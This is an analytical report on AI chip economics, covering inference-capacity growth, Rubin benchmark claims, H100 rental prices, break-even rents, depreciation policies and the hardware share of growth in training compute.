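Epoch AI then applied the index to its estimates of all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up half of the peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but 73% of the inference capacity. Per unit of peak arithmetic, they therefore had about 2.7 times the inference capacity of all the other chips combined:

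(0.73/0.50) ÷ (0.27/0.50) ≈ 2.7

This looks odd because memory bandwidth has long grown more slowly than arithmetic. It did so again from the H200 to the GB300, rising 1.7-fold while dense FP8 arithmetic rose at least 2.3-fold. But the number of requests a system can serve depends on how much memory is left after loading the weights, and on how many chips share one copy of them. The weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up about 1,490 gigabytes in MXFP4, which is too much for one server with eight H200s.

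| System | Total memory | Left after the weights | Left per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s (two servers) | 2,256 GB | 768 GB | 48 GB |
| 72 GB300s (one rack) | 20,736 GB | 19,248 GB | 267 GB |

Each GB300 has twice as much memory as an H200 but 5.6 times as much room for caches. The rack's faster links and FP4 arithmetic also help, though an 8-bit measure of compute does not include the FP4 gain. The index can therefore rise much faster than any single specification.

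Most of this gain won't repeat. The step to Rubin adds only 2.2x per GPU. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

The index leaves out how mature each chip's software is and how efficiently particular models run. When Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, actual throughput was about half the estimate. The ranking still holds if every chip falls short by half, but if older chips fall short by less because their software is better tuned, the eightfold gap between the GB300 and the H200 is too large. The long context also matters, since the B300's measured lead over the H200 was only 2.1x to 2.5x with 8,000-token prompts on smaller systems. The 4.6-fold growth is good evidence that new chips suit long agent sessions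 unusually well, but it does not mean that capacity for inference in general grew that much.

### How much comes from software

In SemiAnalysis's test, software improvements alone raised BF16 training throughput on H100s by 57% during 2024, more than a typical year's gain in hardware performance per dollar. That brought utilization to 54%, so even perfect software could not double throughput from there. Hardwareluxx reports that in MLPerf Training v6.1, unchanged AMD hardware ran about 20% faster than before, and unchanged NVIDIA hardware ran 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model.

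Inference has had more room to improve, especially at high speeds per user. NVIDIA claims that updates to its serving software made GB200s up to five times as fast within four months on jobs that need quick responses. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server, about three times the speed of a newer GB300 rack running the usual software. TileRT compiles the whole process of generating a token into one continuous program.

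Benchmark results are hard to interpret when the chip and the software change together. The best score per accelerator on DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf Inference, a benchmark for running trained models, rose 5.7-fold in a year. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (electrikman.ru, 2026) reports that MLCommons credits the gain to new chips, lower precision and better software.

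### Vera Rubin against GB200

In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack delivered 5 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1, and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. These gains are much larger than one would expect from the specifications. Ibarra and colleagues put the hourly cost of ownership at $3.57 per Rubin GPU and $1.84 per GB200, a ratio of 1.94. The table uses the B200's specifications for the GB200, which is slightly faster at arithmetic. The ranges for Rubin's memory bandwidth and NVLink run from NVIDIA's reduced figures of September 2026 to its original ones.

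| Specification | B200 | Rubin | Ratio | Ratio per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (trillion per second) | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8x | 0.9x |
| Dense FP8 (trillion per second) | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.9x | 2.0x |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 19.2–22 | 2.4–2.75x | 1.2–1.4x |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 180 | 288 | 1.6x | 0.8x |
| NVLink (TB/s) | 1.8 | 3.0–3.6 | 1.7–2.0x | 0.9–1.0x |

NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is higher, at 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, but NVIDIA describes it as sparse performance. Rubin creates this sparsity while the model runs by setting two of every four intermediate values to zero. NVIDIA has published no data on how this affects accuracy, and the DeepSeek R1 tests do not appear to have used it.

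The body of the SemiAnalysis article gives a different picture from its opening. The 5x and 5.4x are Rubin's lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, a speed the GB200 can't reach at all. Against the GB200, the cost advantage depends on the speed per user and on the age of the GB200's software:

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's advantage per dollar over GB200 with 2025 software | Over GB200 with July 2026 software |
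|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | a little over 2x | about 1.5x |
| 200 | 5x | 3x |

The 5x at 200 tokens per second splits into three factors:

1.5 (hardware at ordinary speeds) × 2 (higher speed per user) × 1.7 (a year of GB200 software) ≈ 5

The hardware factor is close to the 1.2x to 1.4x gain in memory bandwidth per dollar, as expected if reading from memory limits the work. The split between hardware and software depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because software improved the GB200 by about 1.4x at low speeds and 1.7x at high ones. Rubin's software is also new, so Rubin's lead may grow.

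The operating point matters because fewer users can share each chip when each user is served faster. At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin costs $4.18 per million tokens. At $3.57 per GPU-hour, each GPU produces only about 237 tokens per second, so serving two users takes roughly three GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues report that even 150 tokens per second is about 50% faster than the premium "fast mode" of leading models, so 1.5x is the more relevant figure for most current services.

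All the Rubin numbers came from CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. The benchmark used prompts of 8,000 tokens on a model that few companies still serve. Ibarra and colleagues think Rubin's extra memory would give it a bigger advantage on a larger model.

MLPerf has since provided results under common rules, although NVIDIA and CoreWeave calculated the ratios themselves. In September, preview systems delivered 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's performance, according to NVIDIA figures reported in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. The last column below uses SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, including $2.36 for the GB300.

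| Test | Compared with | Performance per GPU | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | up to 2.5x | up to 1.7x |
| Inference, Qwen3-VL | GB300 | up to 3.7x | up to 2.4x |
| Training, DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 2.7x | 1.4x |
| Training, Llama 3.1 8B | GB200 | 1.9x | 1.0x |

The costs are as uncertain as the speeds. If a Rubin GPU cost 20% more per hour than SemiAnalysis assumes, the training gains would fall to about 1.2x and 0.8x.

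On a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, NVIDIA (2026) claims a far larger gain for Rubin, with more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. In the underlying results, 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once, while 48 GB300s handled 48. Rubin thus produced about 28 times as many tokens per GPU, which far exceeds any difference in the hardware specifications and the 2.2x in Epoch AI's index. The power figures are also puzzling, at about 3,150 watts per Rubin GPU and 1,250 per GB300, which is below the GB300's 1,400-watt rating. MLCommons has not yet verified the Rubin result. Until someone publishes a GB300 result with a fuller load at the same speed, the claim is better evidence that the baseline was weak than that Rubin is ten times better.

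## Rental prices and useful life of the H100 and other accelerators

Companies can rent AI chips by the hour instead of buying them, either from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) or from neoclouds (smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out GPUs). Rental prices show what a chip is still worth to users as it ages. Owners need this information to judge how many years a chip will keep earning money, and investors need it to judge whether cloud companies are overstating their profits.

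### H100 rents since 2023

The price of an H100-hour depends heavily on the type of rental. On-demand customers pay a posted price and can stop at any time. Spot customers usually pay less, but the provider can take the chips back. Contract customers negotiate the price privately, commit to a fixed period and often pay about a quarter of the total in advance.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The index relies heavily on posted prices, and its ranges cover the middle half of the market.

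| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
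| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The 2023 figures are the least certain. Cheah writes in *$2 H100s* that rents started at about $4.70 and rose above $8, and that providers pushed customers into three-to-five-year contracts at more than $4. Those rates are well above SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts.

Rental prices fell because supply caught up and some demand disappeared. According to Cheah, who runs a company that serves open models, chips that customers had ordered months earlier arrived, and startups with long reservations began reselling hours they no longer needed. Many smaller developers had stopped training their own models and were adapting free ones such as Llama 3, because adapting a model often takes only one server. The largest developers were building their own data centers. By August 2024, small blocks of H100 time cost $1 to $2 an hour, and Cheah advised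 readers against buying the chip.

Amazon reportedly cut its H100 price by 44% in June 2025. The composite index gives hyperscalers extra weight, so this cut probably explains much of its drop from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July.

The one-year contract price reached its low, a midpoint of $1.70, in October 2025 and rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation, and open models. The memory shortage also raised server prices, which led some operators to delay new capacity. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals run through 2028.

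Rents were higher still by autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 an hour for completed neocloud rentals on October 16 and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand prices that week. Amazon was charging $5.97 for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide updated since publication. The guide's prices range from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's cloud.

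### Why the indexes disagree

Each index covers a different part of the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its one-year contract price. It argues that contracts account for most rentals by value and that their prices are rarely public. SemiAnalysis also arranges some of these deals, so it sees real transactions but has a stake in the market.

CF Benchmarks uses on-demand quotes for a single H100, excludes hyperscalers and does not smooth prices over time. Silicon Data (2025) gathers prices from many rental platforms and adjusts for differences in configuration. The index company Ornn uses completed transactions, according to ICE, an exchange operator that plans to base futures contracts on Ornn's index. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices under its Platts brand in December 2026. Platts gets its data from neoclouds and for now covers only short-term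 rentals, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

A shortage may not show up in posted prices at all. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose 38%, while SemiAnalysis's composite price fell by four cents. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, their chips sell out before the price goes up. The share of chips in use is therefore a better early sign of a shortage than the price.

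Transaction prices react faster but can be volatile. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, reports that in late May 2026 Ornn's H100 index rose to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. A few unusual deals can probably move an index of completed rentals, so a single day's reading is weak evidence of a trend.

Changes in the mix of chips can also distort price trends. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price of chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but much of that increase could come from expensive new models joining the listings. The median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 over the same period, or about 22% a year, so the recovery in rents did not reach the oldest hardware.

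### What an owner has to charge

An owner's break-even rent depends on the chip's cost and life, the interest rate and occupancy, the share of hours when someone is renting the chip. Paying off a purchase price P over n years at interest rate r takes a yearly payment of

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

For a $30,000 H100, five years and 10% interest, the payment is $7,914. Suppose that the chip, its share of the server and the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That adds $1,226 a year. At 80% occupancy, the owner rents out the chip for 7,008 hours a year, so the break-even rent is

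($7,914 + $1,226) / 7,008 ≈ $1.30 an hour.

| Life | $30,000, always rented | $30,000, 80% occupancy | $30,000, 60% occupancy | $50,000, 80% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.52 | $1.90 | $2.53 | $3.04 |
| 4 years | $1.22 | $1.53 | $2.03 | $2.43 |
| 5 years | $1.04 | $1.30 | $1.74 | $2.06 |
| 6 years | $0.93 | $1.16 | $1.54 | $1.81 |

CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a vendor's guide, also assumes $30,000 per GPU, based on a price of $240,000 for a complete eight-GPU server. The $50,000 is Cheah's estimate of what an H100 costs to install and maintain in a data center, before electricity and cooling. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, an owner who rented out the GPU for five years at 80% occupancy would recover $30,000 but not $50,000. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, the owner would recover either amount.

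Published break-even figures often rest on generous assumptions. CloudRift subtracts a 20% resale value, spreads the rest over four years of constant use and arrives at $5.48 per server-hour, or $0.69 per GPU-hour. This covers only depreciation and excludes interest, power and idle time. Cheah estimated that a new H100 loses money if its rent starts below $1.65 an hour, assuming that the chip is always rented and that its rent gradually falls by half over five years. The average rent would then be about $1.24 an hour, and 43,800 hours would bring in $54,000, slightly more than the $50,000 cost.

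Investors want a return of more than 10%. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimate that a typical GB300 project returns 15.6% a year over five years. At that rate, the $1.30 in the example becomes $1.47. They calculate that a neocloud must charge at least $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU to earn the same return.

The table is also based on a constant rent. If the rent falls by a third each year, the owner of the $30,000 chip has to charge about $2.32 an hour in the first year to break even over five, and will get only $0.47 an hour in the last. An owner who expects such a decline has good reason to demand a long contract at a fixed price.

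### How fast an old chip's rent should fall

In a competitive market, renters should pay the same for the same amount of work, whichever chip does it. Suppose a new chip offers 1.49 times as much performance per dollar as last year's, the rate Epoch AI found for recent purchases. Owners of the new chip can then charge 1/1.49, or 67%, as much for each unit of work. Owners of the old chip have to match that, so its rent falls by 33% a year:

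- after two years, 1/1.49² ≈ 45% of the original rent remains
- after five years, 1/1.49⁵ ≈ 14% remains

The midpoint of the one-year H100 contract price fell from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026, or about 8% a year. If it had fallen 33% a year, it would have been $0.92. If it had matched the 37.5% annual improvement of NVIDIA's top GPUs in FP16, equivalent to a price decline of about 27% a year, it would have been $1.17.

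But hardware did not improve at a steady 49% in those years, so the next table uses the quarterly averages calculated earlier from Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Performance per dollar of new chips | Predicted H100 rent | Observed one-year rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 1.00x | $3.05 (starting point) | $3.05 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.15x | $2.65 | $2.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.44x | $2.12 | $2.00 |
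| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.19x | $1.39 | $1.95 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.59x | $1.18 | $1.72 |

The predictions would be up to 7% higher without Epoch AI's adjustment for inflation. Until late 2024, rents fell faster than better hardware would explain, because the 2023 shortage was ending. Rents then held up just as Blackwell made computing on new hardware much cheaper.

The A100 also departs from the prediction. Its rent should have fallen about 27% between January and October 2026, but it rose, according to Ornn data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in an October post. News accounts of the post disagree on the size of the increases. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the H100's rent has risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 54%.

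Scarcity is the main reason for the gap. The calculation assumes that an H100 renter could switch to a Blackwell GPU, but for most of 2026 almost all new capacity went into five-year contracts with large customers. Nishball and colleagues put the five-year rent of a GB300 at about $0.70 an hour per quadrillion FP8 operations per second. At that rate, an H100 would cost $1.39 an hour. In spring 2026, customers on one-year contracts were paying about 70% more than that, partly for the shorter commitment and partly because they could not get anything newer.

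Memory also affects rental prices. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth, so the two would rent for the same amount if price depended only on FLOP/s. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reports that Ornn's price for an H200 was $6.53 an hour in November 2026. That is more than twice the $2.74 for an H100 in October. The two prices may come from different indexes, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

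Limited power supports rental prices for older chips by delaying new data centers, but it also threatens those prices by giving owners of sites already at their power limit a reason to replace H100s with more efficient chips.

Better software raises the value of an H100-hour. The 57% gain in training throughput that SemiAnalysis measured during 2024 would make training 36% cheaper at the same hourly rent. Better software also speeds up newer chips, often by more, so it supports old chips' rents only if customers use much more computing when it gets cheaper. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) suggests that customers do respond this way.

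If scarcity is the main cause, rents should fall when supply arrives. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) relays SemiAnalysis data showing that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November 2026, the first monthly decline on record for most contract lengths. SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply:

- An NVIDIA program with several neoclouds is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
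- SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, is building 3 gigawatts and plans to rent out capacity for short periods.
- New US export rules have forced owners to find new tenants for about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting.

SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents for small customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, its chief executive, responded to the SemiAnalysis data by saying that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, and were still rising for large, well-connected clusters. Musk benefits from high rents, though he was also trying to rent GB300s for Grok at the time. Rents for older chips had not fallen by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 rents rose in the last week of November.

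Prices for long leases reflect what the market expects future rents to be. If the market expected rents to fall 33% a year, a five-year lease should cost only about half as much per hour as a one-year lease. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China quoted 84,000 yuan a month, or about $2.18 per GPU-hour, for a five-year lease on an eight-GPU H100 server, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That was only 3% less than the 87,000 yuan quoted for a one-year lease in the northwest. The two quotes come from different regions, and US export rules make H100s hard to replace in China, so they show only that this provider did not expect a steep decline.

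### Useful lives in company accounts

A company that buys a chip spreads the price as an expense over the chip's useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts (straight-line depreciation). For a $30,000 chip, the yearly expense is $10,000 if the useful life is three years, $6,000 if it is five and $5,000 if it is six.

The choice of useful life can make a weak business look strong without changing how much cash the owner has. At $1.70 an hour and 80% occupancy, an H100 brings in $11,914 a year, or $10,688 after paying for power. Depreciating it over six years leaves a reported annual profit of $5,688 before other costs, compared with $688 over three years.

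A longer useful life reduces annual depreciation expense most when spending is growing. A company that buys the same value of chips every year eventually reports the same total annual expense with a three-year or six-year life, because the six-year life halves the annual expense for each purchase but keeps twice as many years of purchases on the books. If purchases double every year, the six-year life makes the total expense about 44% lower.

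The companies' filings give the following lives for servers, with the latest changes they had announced by early 2025:

| Company | Useful life | Latest change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 4 years, January 2023 | A review of its equipment's useful life |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | From 5 to 6 years, January 2024; back to 5 for some equipment, January 2025 | Better hardware, software and data centers for the increase; faster progress in technology, especially AI, for the cut |
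| Meta | 5.5 years | From 5 years, January 2025 | A review of its equipment's useful life |
| Microsoft | 6 years | From 4 years, July 2022 | More efficient software and better technology |
| Oracle | 6 years | From 5 years, June 2024 | A review of its equipment's useful life |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | – | – |

IntuitionLabs also describes Amazon's cut, and Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* takes CoreWeave's figure from its IPO filing. Most of these useful lives cover all servers, including those without GPUs, so they are not direct estimates of how long an AI chip lasts. Amazon and Meta changed their policies in opposite directions in the same month, which suggests that choosing a useful life involves a lot of judgment.

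### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits. He argued that NVIDIA's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, so companies buying so many of them should not have lengthened the period over which they depreciate their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's earnings by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

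The anonymous wiki page *GPU Depreciation* similarly argues that if a chip's economic life is two to three years and companies depreciate it over five to six, they report only about half of the true depreciation.

NVIDIA replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company's A100s were fully booked. He added that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without creating much value.

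Both companies profit from the belief that GPUs last. NVIDIA's chief executive had undermined its case in March 2025, when he joked that nobody would take the older Hopper chips even for free once Blackwell was shipping in volume. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* takes a middle position. It agrees that new chips, rather than breakdowns, determine how fast old ones lose value, but argues that this loss is too unpredictable for any accounting schedule to capture. Ornn sells financial products that insure against the loss.

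Burry's argument moves too quickly from the length of a product cycle to the length of a useful life. An old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power, space and staff, even if a much better chip exists. How much value it has lost depends on the path of rents. If rents fall 33% a year and operating costs are small, the chip's value falls at the same rate:

| Years after purchase | Value if rents fall 33% a year | Book value, 3-year life | Book value, 4-year life | Book value, 6-year life |
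|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 45% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

A four-year life fits this decline best. Six years is too long, but three is too short after the first year.

Actual H100 rents allow a more direct test. If an H100 entered service in April 2023, lasts six years and always earns the current one-year contract rent, the share of its lifetime rent still to come should be close to its book value as a share of its original cost.

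| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rent | $1.70 | $2.40 |
| Book value with a six-year life | 58% | 50% |
| Rent still to come, if rents stay flat | 50% | 51% |
| Rent still to come, if rents fall 33% a year | 35% | 38% |

When Burry made his accusation, the six-year life looked somewhat too long even if rents stopped falling, and much too long if they fell as fast as hardware improved. SemiAnalysis recalls that most observers at the time expected a steep decline. Rents recovered in 2026, which brought the H100's book value into line with its rent. Burry's concern was reasonable on the evidence of late 2025, but rents since then do not support a life of two to three years for H100s bought in 2023.

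### How long chips stay in use

The contract renewals that SemiAnalysis and CoreWeave describe are consistent with the rental prices, but they are anecdotes from companies involved in the market, and a shortage makes almost any working chip easy to rent. SpaceX's attempt to find new customers for about 50,000 H200s is a better test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on these chips, although Musk says it will probably stay. SpaceX is offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, according to Sen. That is 23% below Ornn's price but still more than three times the break-even rent of an H200 at CloudRift's server price, using the five-year assumptions above.

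Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from NVIDIA's V100 onward, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. This is longer than Burry's product cycle. The figure slightly overstates how long chips are used for frontier training, because developers publish a model some months after training it, but chips can still be used for inference or smaller training runs afterwards. Epoch AI also gives a median of about two years for all notable models. That figure must measure something else, because frontier models are notable too, so the last notable model trained on a chip can't appear before the last frontier one.

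Cloud companies keep some GPUs much longer. Ornn notes that Microsoft retired its K80, P100 and P40 servers in 2023, seven to nine years after those chips launched, and its V100 servers about 7.5 years after launch. These figures overstate how long the servers were in use, since Microsoft bought many of the chips after launch. The retirement dates also don't show how many customers were still renting the servers or at what price.

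Breakdowns appear to limit useful life less than new products do, but the evidence is limited. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty HBM caused 72. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and 57% would remain after six years. The real loss is probably smaller because a restart or a repair fixes many faults. One training run early in the chips' life can't show whether failures become more common with age.

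Resale prices would be the most direct evidence of value, but few sellers publish them. Based on what data center operators told it, CloudRift assumes that an H100 server is worth 20% of its original price after four years and that newer servers are worth 30%. By contrast, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in China in September 2026, or about $64,000 per GPU. Even at the highest local rent, 85,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need 40 months to recover that price, before paying for power. SMM cautions that a single quote can't represent the market.

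If Rubin GPUs become plentiful at the $4.92 an hour that Nishball and colleagues calculate, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.56 an hour to match their price per unit of FP8 arithmetic, or $0.75 to $0.86 to match their price per unit of memory bandwidth. Either rent would still cover the H100's electricity, about $0.18 per rented hour in the earlier example, but an H100 with three years of book life left would be worth far less than the $15,000 in its owner's accounts. Nishball and colleagues think Rubin's rent could be nearly twice as high while demand exceeds supply, in which case an H100 could rent for about $1.10 an hour and still match Rubin's price for FP8 work.

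## How much better chips have added to training compute

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. For frontier language models, it has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Chips have improved far more slowly, so most of the growth must come from other sources.

### Spending and FLOP per dollar

Training compute equals the money a developer spends on a training run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

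growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year. If a dollar buys 1.4x as much computation each year, training compute grows 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9x a year, close to the observed 5x. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about 21% of this growth (ln 1.4 / ln 4.9) and higher spending for the other 79%. In a 10,000-fold increase, higher spending would contribute a factor of about 1,400 and cheaper computation a factor of 7.

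The close match only weakly confirms the 1.4x figure, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in training compute is wide, at 4x to 6x a year. With spending growing 3.5x a year, FLOP per dollar could be growing from 1.14x to 1.7x a year, a range that includes all the main chip-level estimates.

### What the growth of AI supercomputers implies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the machines that train these models. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

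To find AI supercomputers, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms like "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster," covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, which produced about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. The researchers also used the Top500 list, Epoch AI's data on notable models and searches by Chinese-language analysts. After they removed planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, 470 of their 825 entries remained. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that opened from 2019 onward and ranked in the world's top ten at the time.

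| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5x | 2.4–2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5–1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5–1.7x |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9x | 1.8–2.1x |
| Power | 2.0x | 1.6–2.2x |

Dividing performance growth by cost growth gives the gain per dollar:

2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32x a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

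This is near the bottom of the 30% to 50% range from studies of individual chips. It's lower than the 1.6x gain per chip because the hardware cost per chip also rose, by about 1.19x a year (1.9/1.6).

The agreement with the chip studies is partly a result of how costs were estimated. Few owners publish what they paid, so Pilz and colleagues estimated most costs from chip prices. They multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. Because these factors are the same for every system, they don't affect the growth rate, which mostly reflects the trend in chip prices. The estimates would not show, for example, a rise in networking's share of the cost.

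Between the leading machines of 2019 and March 2025, performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in about six years, or 8% a year. The 2019 leader was Summit, a US government system with about 28,000 V100s that cost around $200 million in 2025 dollars. The 2025 leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. It had 57 times Summit's 16-bit performance at 35 times the cost. Summit's owner reportedly got close to a 50% discount on its GPUs, but even if Summit had cost twice as much, the gain would be only about 21% a year.

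The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Performance grew 2.5x a year among new top-ten systems, but the record grew only about 1.9x a year from Summit, which opened before 2019 and was far above the later trend line. The record rose 57-fold over the same period, compared with almost 300-fold if it had grown 2.5x a year.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The data include 20% to 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. The missing TPU systems are probably a bigger problem for the estimated growth rates than the low overall coverage, because some of them could have ranked in the top ten.

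### Chips, training time and utilization

Training compute also depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × training time × utilization

Pilz and colleagues report that the largest training runs got 1.4x longer each year, and they assume a constant utilization of 40%. With their other growth rates, this gives

1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4 × 1.0 ≈ 3.6x a year,

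which is well short of 5x. Part of the gap arises because the sample includes government systems, which grew more slowly, and counts only 16-bit speed. Company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year when measured in the fastest format each chip supports, from 32 bits down to 8. With longer training, that makes 4.2x, the same growth that an estimate cited in the study gives for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

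Reaching 5x would take another factor of 1.19 each year. Higher utilization could supply that for only about five years, by which time it would have risen from 40% to almost 100%. Developers could also use a larger share of each machine, since the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

The computing capacity of the largest data centers has grown faster recently. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. If training runs also kept getting 1.4x longer each year, training compute would grow 4.6x a year.

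A 1.6x gain per chip accounts for about 37% of the logarithmic growth in training compute (ln 1.6 / ln 3.6), compared with 21% for cheaper computation in the calculation based on spending. Some of the gain per chip came from buying more expensive chips, which that calculation counts as spending.

### Growth in capacity sold

The largest training runs use only part of the world's AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin chips, for which NVIDIA had recorded no sales by the end of July.

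The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales data gave a higher rate, 3.3x a year, because its trend started in 2022 and included the 2023 surge. It also lists units, capacity and cost for each chip in each quarter, so the growth can be split into its parts. The table adds up the figures for NVIDIA and Google because data for other companies start only in 2024.

| Growth in quarterly sales | Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Average per year |
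|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2.46x | 1.12x | 1.66x |
| Capacity per chip | 1.05x | 2.80x | 1.71x |
| **Total capacity** | **2.58x** | **3.12x** | **2.84x** |
| Spending | 2.54x | 1.71x | 2.08x |
| Capacity per dollar | 1.01x | 1.83x | 1.36x |

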